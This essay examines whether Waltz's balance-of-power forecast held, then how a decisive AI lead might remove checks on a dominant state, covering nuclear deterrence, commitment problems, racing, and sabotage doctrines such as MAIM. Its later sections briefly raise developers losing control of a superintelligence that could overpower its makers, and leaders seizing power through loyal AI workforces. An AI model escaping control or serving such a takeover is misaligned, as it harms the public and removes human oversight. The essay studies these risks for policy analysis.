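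In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz counted efforts to increase economic capability as internal balancing. By that definition, nearly every growing country is balancing against somebody. A narrower definition, which counts only efforts made in response to another state's power, is more convincing. After the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American components in 2018 and then restricted chip sales, Beijing invested heavily in making its own chips, in response both to American power and to how the United States had used it.

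China's choice of weapons is better evidence for Waltz. In March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and China could not effectively threaten them. It soon ordered Russian destroyers with missiles suited to attacking large warships, and later developed missiles that could hit ships and bases far from its coast. A country worried only about Taiwan, Japan or India would have had less need for such weapons.

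China paid for its military build-up without spending a much larger share of its economy on defence. If an economy grows by 8 per cent a year and the government always spends 2 per cent of it on defence, the military budget grows almost sevenfold in 25 years. American power helps to explain what China bought, but China could afford so much mostly because its economy grew.

China's nuclear build-up is harder to fit to Waltz's theory. He thought that China's small arsenal might already be enough for deterrence in 2000, and that parity did not require equal numbers. By that reasoning, China did not need hundreds more warheads. Its leaders may have feared that better American missile defences and more accurate conventional weapons could one day disarm them. If so, China was balancing, but its government trusted small arsenals less than Waltz did.

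Waltz also argued that American conduct had long determined relations between China and Russia. China moved closer to Moscow after the Second World War, when it feared the United States, and towards Washington in the 1970s, when it feared the Soviet Union more. In the late 1980s, as Soviet power declined, China's relations with Washington began to sour. In February 2022 China and Russia proclaimed a friendship without limits and jointly opposed NATO enlargement. China has since bought Russian oil and sold Russia electronics and machine tools that its arms factories need.

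The partnership between China and Russia is external balancing in motive, but it has not gone very far. No treaty obliges them to defend each other, and China has not recognised Russia's annexation of Crimea. The partnership secures China's long northern border and helps Russia keep fighting in Ukraine, but it adds a declining economy to a much larger one and so does little to change the distribution of power. China has also set up institutions without American membership, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Stuenkel finds several examples of balancing elsewhere but does not count these institutions, because they let China pick whichever forum suits it.

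Most other strong states did not balance against the United States. Lind observes that many of its allies cut their forces after 1991. *Asia Has No Hegemon*, from Australia's Lowy Institute, describes US allies in Asia, apart from Thailand, as closer to Washington than at any time since the Cold War. They moved closer because China had become stronger and was nearby, as balance-of-threat theory would predict. Waltz foresaw that China's rise would alarm Japan, but he expected Japan to become a separate pole as a result.

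### American allies since 2025

Since Donald Trump returned to office, several allies have kept their ties with the United States while preparing for it to abandon or coerce them, which scholars call hedging. According to Quillette's *Power Beyond Realpolitik*, an opinion article, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told the 2026 Munich Security Conference that "a divide has opened up between Europe and the United States". The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, wanted Europe to be able to stand on its own feet. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of a "rupture" in world order and, like the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed a coalition of lesser democratic powers.

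They have also acted. In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its borrowing limit. The European Union created a €150 billion loan fund for weapons, most of whose components must come from Europe or close partners, and Canada negotiated to join it. In July Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. Waltz had written that if the two countries merged their nuclear forces to form the core of a European military organisation, the world would begin to treat Europe as a major force. Coordination falls well short of a merger, but it is a step towards one.

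Much of this spending is not balancing against the United States. Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave European governments a reason to rearm regardless of who was president in Washington. Trump had demanded that they spend more, and in June 2025 NATO members promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and related needs by 2035. European governments also kept buying American weapons, partly to give to Ukraine. Those that feared an American withdrawal were making up for too little American power in Europe.

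Governments did make a few moves out of fear of American coercion. In January 2026, while Trump was demanding Greenland, several European countries sent small numbers of soldiers there. They presented this as preparation for Arctic security, but Trump's tariff threat suggests he took it as opposition. The same month, Canada agreed to lower its tariffs on Chinese electric cars in return for easier access to the Chinese market for its farm products. It had joined Washington in penalising those cars only fifteen months earlier.

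These moves have barely changed the distribution of power so far, because armies and arms factories take years to build. They also came after a change in American conduct, when the American lead over China was smaller than in 2000. If unbalanced power by itself repelled other states, the allies should have started hedging when the imbalance was greatest.

### Whether the forecast could have failed

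A prediction with no date can always come true later. Vasquez (1997) made a broader version of this complaint about realism in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, using a test from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scientists can rescue any theory from awkward facts by adding assumptions, so he judged whole series of theories. A series progresses if each revision predicts something new that turns out to be true, and it degenerates if the revisions only explain away failures.

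Vasquez thought that research on balancing was degenerating because its theories, though each could be proved wrong, together covered almost anything a state might do. He compared this to a bet on the terms "Heads, I win; tails, you lose". Walt found that states oppose threats rather than power, and called this a refinement of Waltz. Schweller found that states often join the stronger side, and called that realism too. Christensen and Snyder explained why states sometimes leave others to resist an aggressor.

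Vasquez also criticised how realists answered the historian Paul Schroeder, who had found that most European states between 1648 and 1945 did not balance against the main threats to them, and often hid from the danger or joined the stronger side. Two of Waltz's defenders replied that his theory allows for balancing to fail when there are several great powers. But there were several throughout that period, and when there are only two, neither has another great power to ally with. Vasquez asked what period could then test the theory.

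Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, replied that states plainly both balance and bandwagon, and that the newer work examines when they choose one or the other. Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, objected that Vasquez had grouped together realists with different assumptions. He also argued that theories should be judged by how much they explain rather than how well they predict, and that test results are always open to dispute. In 2000 he added that counting how often states balance cannot refute the theory, because it predicts only a strong tendency to balance among major states.

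Waltz was right that Schweller's findings should be neither credited to him nor held against him. His view of prediction is harder to accept. In the same 2000 essay, he mentioned a scholar who had said that a return to multipolarity would vindicate realists, and added, "Seldom do signs of vindication appear so promptly." If early signs of success count for the theory, then long delays and failures should count against it. A seismologist can't say when a fault will next slip either, but she can estimate how often it does, and a long enough quiet period would prove her wrong, whereas Waltz gave no such rate.

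Unless it specifies how soon or why unipolarity will end, Waltz's forecast would probably come true even if his theory were wrong. If a dominant state had a 3 per cent chance each year of losing its lead for any reason, such as bad government at home or faster growth abroad, its chance of having lost that lead would be 53 per cent after 25 years, 78 per cent after 50 and 95 per cent after 100.

A fairer test would have named observations and a deadline in 2000. Twenty-five years seems generous, since Waltz's own example of slow balancing, the Franco-Russian response to the German-Austrian alliance of 1879, took fifteen. These four would have counted against him:

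| Observation by 2025 | Did it happen? |
|---|---|
| China grows rich but cannot threaten American forces near its coast | No |
| China and Russia are no closer to each other than in 2000 | No |
| Japan still has no nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Most of the other rich countries are still American allies | Yes |

The first two observations would have been more damaging, because China was Waltz's strongest candidate and had the most reason to fear American power. The other two show that countries can go decades without arming against a much stronger state if they have a treaty with it and a more alarming neighbour. Waltz accepted that a dominant power might suppress balancing in this way, as he thought the United States had in Europe, but he did not expect it to work for so long in Japan.

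## What follows if an AI lead removes every external check

Waltz thought unbalanced power was dangerous but expected it to end, whereas a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) might last. Several American companies are trying to build systems that do most or all mental work better than people, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) calls powerful AI. Some writers believe that a country with sole possession of such systems could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

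An AI lead that removed every external check would go far beyond unipolarity. In the 1990s the United States was the only great power, but Russia could still destroy American cities.

No country has such an advantage now. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in the large clusters of chips that train and run AI, and China had about 15 per cent. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal therefore calls the AI world bipolar. This section assumes that one country alone gains such an advantage, and makes the further assumption that this would remove every external check.

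### Four checks on a dominant state

| Check | A case where it mattered | How AI might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Kennedy chose a blockade of Cuba over bombing in 1962 | It could find hidden weapons, block orders to launch or improve missile defence |
| Allies' consent | Turkey refused to let American troops cross its territory in 2003 | Long-range and unmanned weapons could need fewer foreign bases |
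| Trade dependence | Trump cut tariffs on China in 2025 after it restricted rare-earth exports | Automated research and factories could replace imports |
| Need for soldiers and taxpayers | Clinton withdrew from Somalia after eighteen American deaths | Machines could do the fighting and much of the work that pays for it |

The need for soldiers and taxpayers is an internal check, but foreigners can make use of it, as the Somali fighters did.

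### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, discussed three ways to take that ability away. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the surviving missiles.

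Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining sonar with measurements of small magnetic disturbances and satellite images of faint wakes. The defender can cheaply counter this, for example by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks. AI might find these in satellite images faster than human analysts, but decoys and netting over roads would make that harder.

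An attacker would have to find nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at the same moment. If it had a 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would find all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. Any submarine it missed could carry as many as 200 warheads. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, similarly writes in her summary that even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would be a huge gamble. Against an arsenal of 600 warheads, roughly the size of China's in 2025, such a strike would leave 30.

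Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack destroys the government. Missile defence is harder still. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

The political scientist James Fearon reaches the same conclusion in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can test a disarming strike in advance, so no computer could reliably estimate its chance of success. A country that feared for its missiles could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory or hide them on the seabed. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which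 the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous for any great power, and even enormous growth from AI would not change that.

Coates, in a paper still unpublished when Patell and Guest cited it, also thinks that technical conditions make a decisive advantage unlikely. The opposing view is that these obstacles assume a modest lead. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead could make possible a disarming strike that would leave the victim at the attacker's mercy within hours. Lalwani accepts that very rapid progress could change her assessment, because countermeasures take time to build. As a partial precedent, the American navy was at times good at tracking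 Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

The doubts are persuasive against the claim that AI would make a first strike safe. They are less reassuring if a leader is willing to gamble, and they apply directly only to the nine countries with nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could make conventional forces more effective against countries without them. Most countries would therefore still depend on an ally's nuclear weapons or on the other three checks.

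### Trade, allies and citizens

Trade dependence restrains a state most while it is building its lead. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *Part III* of a report on controls built into AI chips that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. A country that wanted to dominate the others would first need their machines and materials. Later, the others could come to depend on the leader. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from computing power or models during a dispute over taxes or regulation, so a government that relied on American systems would have something to lose by resisting Washington.

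Allies can still refuse to buy American AI, and Segal thinks they may do so if Washington bullies its own companies and foreign customers lose trust in those companies. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states are all trying to control some part of the technology themselves. They may not succeed, because the leading models need huge amounts of energy, chips and capital.

Soldiers and taxpayers would probably remain necessary for longer than enthusiasts expect. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. But the law already lags behind autonomous weapons. Patell and Guest examine a 2014 bill that would have required presidents to consult Congress before significant armed conflicts, defined as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than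 a week. An attack by autonomous weapons could meet neither condition.

### Waltz's argument without any checks

Suppose, despite these doubts, that a lead in AI did remove all four checks. Waltz expected a government without rivals to follow its own impulses, but other states and its own citizens could still make it suffer for some of its mistakes. Without those checks, a president who repeated Trump's demand for Greenland would meet no effective resistance. Waltz also expected a dominant state to take on too much and weaken itself. If machines did its fighting and produced its wealth, it could keep making mistakes abroad without weakening itself.

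An AI lead also makes it less clear whose impulses would go unchecked. Waltz treated each state as a single actor, but private companies are building the leading AI systems. American firms invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while Washington spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, one of the leading companies, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal concludes that nobody has settled whether firms or the state should govern the technology. Fearon doubts that a country could safely give such power even to its own leaders, because "no accountability mechanisms could be secure enough". He cites research on how a head of state or a company's leaders might seize power with an AI workforce loyal only to them. In that case, the country's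 own citizens would be in danger before foreigners were.

Other governments would become alarmed before the lead was complete. In 1991 the Soviet Union collapsed so quickly that nobody had time to prevent American dominance. But governments could watch an AI lead develop, and they would have the most reason to act while they still could. Aarne and Petrie expect states that are falling behind to use their military and economic leverage before it loses its value.

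This alarm could arise even if a decisive advantage is impossible. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly considers how both AI progress and beliefs about it affect the risks countries take when they bring AI into nuclear forces. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before powerful AI arrives would be the most dangerous, whereas Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because competitors neglect safety.

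Foreign governments may also treat private AI systems as state power. Patell and Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American strength. Some forecasts call a preventive war over AI likely and others call it improbable. Fearon's reassurance helps only if the governments that might start such a war find it convincing.

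AI might change Waltz's argument most by preventing balance from returning, because AI systems can help design better AI systems. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one a year behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is twice as capable, but if it doubles every month, the leader is about 4,000 times as capable. Aarne and Petrie say that laggards might find it practically impossible to catch up while such growth continued, and Segal sees the same risk for middle powers.

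Growth of that kind would presumably slow eventually, and a country one year behind would then reach the same level a year later. A temporary lead therefore becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop others from catching up, for example by seizing their chips or destroying their laboratories. If suppressing rivals cut the leader's yearly chance of losing its position from 3 per cent to 0.1 per cent, its chance of still being dominant after a century would rise from 5 per cent to 90 per cent. Waltz's confidence came from a history in which no leader could hold rivals back so effectively for long, though Qin did destroy all of its rivals.

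### Whether the leader could promise restraint

If balancing might fail, weaker states would want the leader to bind itself in advance. Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examine how the United States could commit to restraint, which they define as choosing not to threaten other countries' survival even if powerful AI made that easy. The purpose is to protect Americans from a war that a frightened rival might start.

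The commitment problem seen in NATO enlargement is worse with an AI lead, for two reasons. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain a government today may seem trivial once AI has made that government far richer and safer. The type-shift problem is that the government itself may change, because voters choose new leaders or because overwhelming power changes the existing ones.

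A common way to make a promise believable is to tie one's hands by arranging a penalty for breaking it. Suppose that an aggressive American government would gain 100 points by subjugating a rival, while each side would lose 40 in a preventive war. The government publicly promises restraint, and would lose 30 points of reputation if it broke its word. Once it has a decisive advantage, it gains nothing by keeping the promise and 70 points by breaking it, so it breaks it. Because the promise might avert a war, an aggressive government would make it just as a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from it. In Patell and Guest's model, the promise binds an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain, which here is 100 points.

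It is hard to see who would penalize the leading state for breaking its promises. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit. Other governments usually punish a cheat in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage would hardly need their cooperation. Spending money in advance would not prove good intentions either, because an aggressive government gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war and so will pay at least as much to look harmless.

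Now suppose the penalty is large enough, but the rival fears a change of government or a change of mind before the advantage arrives. If subjugation would cost the rival 200 points and war 40, it should hold off from war only while it thinks the chance of such a change is at most 40 out of 200, or 20 per cent. With a 2 per cent risk each year, the cumulative chance passes 20 per cent in the twelfth year. A decisive advantage lasts indefinitely by definition, so a promise would have to survive much longer than twelve years.

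Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would do more than raise the price of cheating. Their modest proposals include appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress a larger say over the use of force, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave. The ambitious ones they call speculative:

| Proposal | How it would work | A limit they admit |
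|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure guarantees | AI systems lack the abilities needed to subjugate a country, or refuse to use them | Nobody can yet make systems refuse reliably, or prove that no secret system exists |
| Escrow | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them | It might take them back by force, or no longer care about losing them |
| Active shields | Weapons can fire only in response to an attack | Either side might deceive the sensors, and ordinary weapons would remain |
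| Automatic degradation | An American first strike triggers damage to key American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres | An adversary might fake the trigger, and new systems might not have one |

Even an AI system that refused to design weapons could do research that others turned into weapons, or help build a successor without its limits. Patell and Guest also think the United States would be very unlikely to accept the most demanding of these measures today.

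They are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which rivals are unsure of almost everything. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would get it if so, and an even chance that it would then use it to subjugate others. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent, already below the 20 per cent limit in the example. Modest measures could then make a real difference. These measures would help least if AI developed in the way that is most alarming on Waltz's argument, because each success would remove some of the doubt that had kept rivals calm.

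Aarne and Petrie also consider agreements to keep AI capabilities roughly equal, for instance by limiting computing power, sharing the best models or letting each side disable some of the other's chips. A leading country would much prefer to guarantee only that it will not threaten others' sovereignty. Countries that are behind have good reason to refuse such a limited guarantee, because they may have no leverage left by the time somebody invents an unforeseen weapon.

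### Whether American dominance would be safer

Many American technology leaders say that the United States must reach powerful AI before China does. In February 2026 the writer Robert Wright asked in his newsletter, Nonzero, whether American dominance would be good. He granted for the sake of argument that China's authoritarian system made its victory especially worrying. But he judged countries by how they treat other countries, and by that test the United States did badly. China had not launched a military assault on a sovereign state since invading Vietnam in 1979. Since then the United States had invaded Grenada, Panama and Iraq, bombed Serbia and Iran, and attacked Venezuela. In Wright's view, all of these actions violated the United Nations Charter. He suggested that an extraterrestrial observer would not obviously conclude that China was the more dangerous candidate for world dominance.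 He added that the United States was massing forces for another attack on Iran, which came at the end of that month.

The record is real, but Wright's summary makes China look more restrained than it was. In 1988 its navy killed dozens of Vietnamese in a clash over a reef. The summary also compares countries in very different positions. For most of those decades the United States was dominant, while China was much weaker and had American forces near its coast. If position shapes conduct, as Waltz thought, China's restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage. The American record would then be a warning about unchecked power, whoever held it. That would support Wright's conclusion better than his comparison does.

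How a government treats its own people also matters more if dominance turns into rule. China has imprisoned critics and detained huge numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and people under its control could expect similar treatment. Americans can vote their leaders out and sue them, but foreigners under American dominance could do neither unless the United States gave them those rights.

One reply to Wright is that abundance would leave the United States little reason to dominate anyone. Patell and Guest suggest that it could use AI simply to outgrow its adversaries, and that it would lose something real by ruling as a tyrant when it could be admired instead. They doubt that this loss would be enough by itself to deter it. Wealth would weaken the motive for plunder, but it would also make domination cheaper, and few recent American wars were fought for plunder. Fear would remain too,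 because a leader who held back would have to accept that a rival might later build the same systems.

Liberal institutions might still restrain the leading state. Courts, elections and a free press limit American presidents, and Congress could pass stronger laws before any decisive advantage arrived. But Congress's recent record of checking the use of force is discouraging. Presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without its approval, and the law on covert action lets them notify only a few congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. A secret attack with new weapons could be over before most members heard of it.

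The best reply is that power can be dangerous whoever wields it, as Waltz claims, without being equally dangerous in every country's hands. Someone who thinks China would govern the world worse can therefore prefer an American lead while fearing both. Wright does not deny this, and he says that a Chinese lead would not comfort him. He wants the two countries to talk, with some form of international governance as the long-term aim. The comparison is a reason to prefer an American advantage only if some country is bound to win one. If Fearon and Winter-Levy are right about nuclear weapons, probably no country will, and one that tried would frighten its rivals without ever becoming safe from them.

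## Arguments for and against seeking decisive AI superiority

Some people who build AI think the United States should seek a lead that no rival could overcome. They accept that such power would be dangerous, but they expect some country to acquire it, and they want a democracy to acquire it first.

### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the fullest versions of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner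 thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, a claim that Fearon and Winter-Levy dispute.

He did not think the American lead was safe. China could already make adequate AI chips, and in ten years it had built about as much electrical generating capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal American algorithms. He feared that if China won, its leaders could make their rule permanent by using robot police that never disobey. He wanted democracies to win partly because he was unsure which values were right and trusted open societies to correct their mistakes.

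Aschenbrenner also thought a large lead would make AI safer. Suppose developers need an extra six months to make sure they can control a new system. With a two-year lead, they could take the time and still be eighteen months ahead, but with a two-month lead they would fall four months behind, so they would probably take the risk. He dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful" because each side could gain too much by breaking it. Instead, he proposed that the United States offer rivals a deal once they could see that they had lost. Under the terms quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), the United States would leave its rivals alone and share the benefits, and they would accept limits on the technology. By then, the rivals could no longer enforce the American side of the deal.

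Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar proposal in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, and hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991". Waltz, however, dated the problem of unbalanced power to 1991. A coalition could be safer than a single dominant state if its members could check one another, which would require several of them to have the chips and the models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still wanted democracies to stay ahead, but argued that they should not use AI for mass surveillance of their own citizens. Amodei sells AI systems and Aschenbrenner runs a fund that bets on AI, so both stood to gain from policies that favour American AI.

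The American government has adopted only part of this case. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with the president's statement that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but most of its measures were more ordinary, such as loosening regulation, building data centres and exporting American AI to allies. The National Security Strategy published that December described AI as decisive for future military power but rejected global domination as an American aim.

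Trump then agreed to let Nvidia sell China one of its more powerful AI chips, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government would be very unlikely to do this if it expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the others. In 2025 the United States sought a general technological lead, which advocates of superiority would consider far from enough.

### A race that defeats its purpose

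In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is extremely dangerous if the advocates' own assumptions are true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the state that developed it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

Katzke and Futerman first argue that seeking superiority could lead to war. If Chinese leaders think an American project will leave them defenceless, they have a reason to attack it before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a significant risk of this. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. The project might stay secret, but it would be hard to hide because it would need many researchers and vast amounts of electricity and chips. Or China might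 expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American AI work, the lead disappears, and if it cannot, China has more reason to attack.

China might know it was losing the AI race and still not attack, for fear of American retaliation. Katzke and Futerman reply that Chinese leaders might hope a limited attack would not escalate. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly went to war. The game is weak evidence of what a government would do, though, because its players did not face real retaliation.

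The second danger they describe is that the developers lose control of the system. An AI able to defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. A decisive advantage would also require very fast progress, since rivals could match or stop slow progress. Fast progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the system.

The third danger, which Fearon also raises, is that whoever controlled the system could seize power at home. A victory meant to protect liberal democracy from China could therefore end it in the United States.

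Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. Changing the payoffs changes the answer a great deal:

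| Payoff for racing alone | Payoff for holding back alone | Chance that the rival holds back needed to justify restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 8 | 0 | 33% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |
| 12 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

The third row fits their own assumptions best, because they hold that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst outcome. Restraint then requires a lot of trust. The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. The RAND newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) opens with that comparison.

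In another of their examples, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they regard both outcomes as equally bad, they will build it. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, so the case for restraint depends heavily on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

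### Sabotage as a deterrent

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect rivals to use force to stop any bid for AI superiority. Much like Waltz, they attribute this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) to states' need for safety rather than a wish to dominate. They argue that a superintelligence threatens rival states whether its makers keep control of it or lose it, so those states will disable the project before it succeeds.

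Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state might begin by spying on its rival, then secretly corrupt the data or software used to train the AI. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and then bomb the building, though they think bombing would probably be unnecessary. The defender could not easily prevent such attacks. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They therefore reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They also argue that satellites would easily spot it and that many of the best researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens.

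They think this deterrent already exists but needs maintenance. They say each side should make clear what would provoke an attack, build its data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) offers some support from game theory. Its models tend towards mutual sabotage, though Root finds that growing shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible.

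Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, as a model of covert sabotage. Iran replaced the machines and later installed many more, and in 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear program but did not stop it, even though Iran was much weaker than its attackers.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Mazarr doubts that the United States or China would believe the other's threat to attack its AI sites. He points out that neither could hit hundreds of sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, because there is no obvious point at which a rival's AI becomes intolerable. Two governments watching each other for such a point could easily start a war by mistake.

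He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Under nuclear deterrence, a government that waited could still retaliate. MAIM works only if each side can disable the other's AI, and a government that waits may lose its last chance to do so.

Mazarr proposes instead that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while the United States keeps up in AI and makes its data centres and infrastructure harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, and aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. Mazarr also wants the United States to hide and disperse some of its AI systems so that nobody can destroy them, but hidden systems are what a nervous rival would find least reassuring.

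### How likely preventive war is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways a race for AGI could lead to preventive war, but judge war unlikely in absolute terms. Burdette and three other RAND researchers also wrote an article on six ways AI could cause a war; RAND summarised its advice as not to lose sleep over them.

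Katzke and Futerman sound much more alarmed, but they ask only what governments would do if they already believed that superintelligence would be decisive. Burdette and Demelash also consider whether governments will come to believe this. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a government comes to believe a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and a 30 per cent chance that it would then attack. The overall chance of war is only 3 per cent, even though war is a serious danger once a government holds that belief.

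Mazarr thinks there will probably never be a moment when someone is about to win everything at once, because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about AGI could make leaders either more anxious to act or less willing to gamble.

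Nuclear history suggests that great powers are reluctant to attack each other's weapons programmes. In the 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and in the early 1960s American officials considered destroying China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country. States have attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which could reply with nuclear weapons. On this record, an attack on American or Chinese data centres is unlikely. A weaker country that tried to build its own advanced AI against the leader's wishes would have much less protection.

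Burdette and Demelash conclude that states are relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A likely reason is that a state with a monopoly knows what it has and expects to win, whereas a state that is behind has to act on a guess. If they are right, the main risk comes from the dominant state, which fits Waltz's warning better than the fear of a desperate challenger does.

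*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a mainstream institute in Washington, recommends a planning exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also advises preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first.

### The replies

Offensive realists have an answer to Waltz. Mearsheimer held that global control is out of reach except for a state that could destroy its rivals with nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation. An AI lead that defeated nuclear deterrence would give a state that ability. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen note a new interest in offensive realism in Washington.

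Under offensive realism, Chinese leaders have the same reason to seek superiority as American leaders, and they also have reason not to trust American assurances. Even a government that accepts the theory has to weigh the value of superiority, the chance of achieving it, and the damage a war would do.

Lonergan and Jensen favour restraint. They argue that nuclear weapons already keep the United States safe, so a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it were large enough to threaten American territory. They want the United States to spend less on military commitments abroad and more on the domestic economy, and to coerce China less, partly because China processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Lonergan treats MAIM as an example of hype about AI.

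They favor restraint in the use of force but not in AI development. They want lighter regulation and think the United States should try to lead the world in AI, so their policy would not slow the race. It also assumes that nuclear deterrence will survive. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, they have no answer to a Chinese lead.

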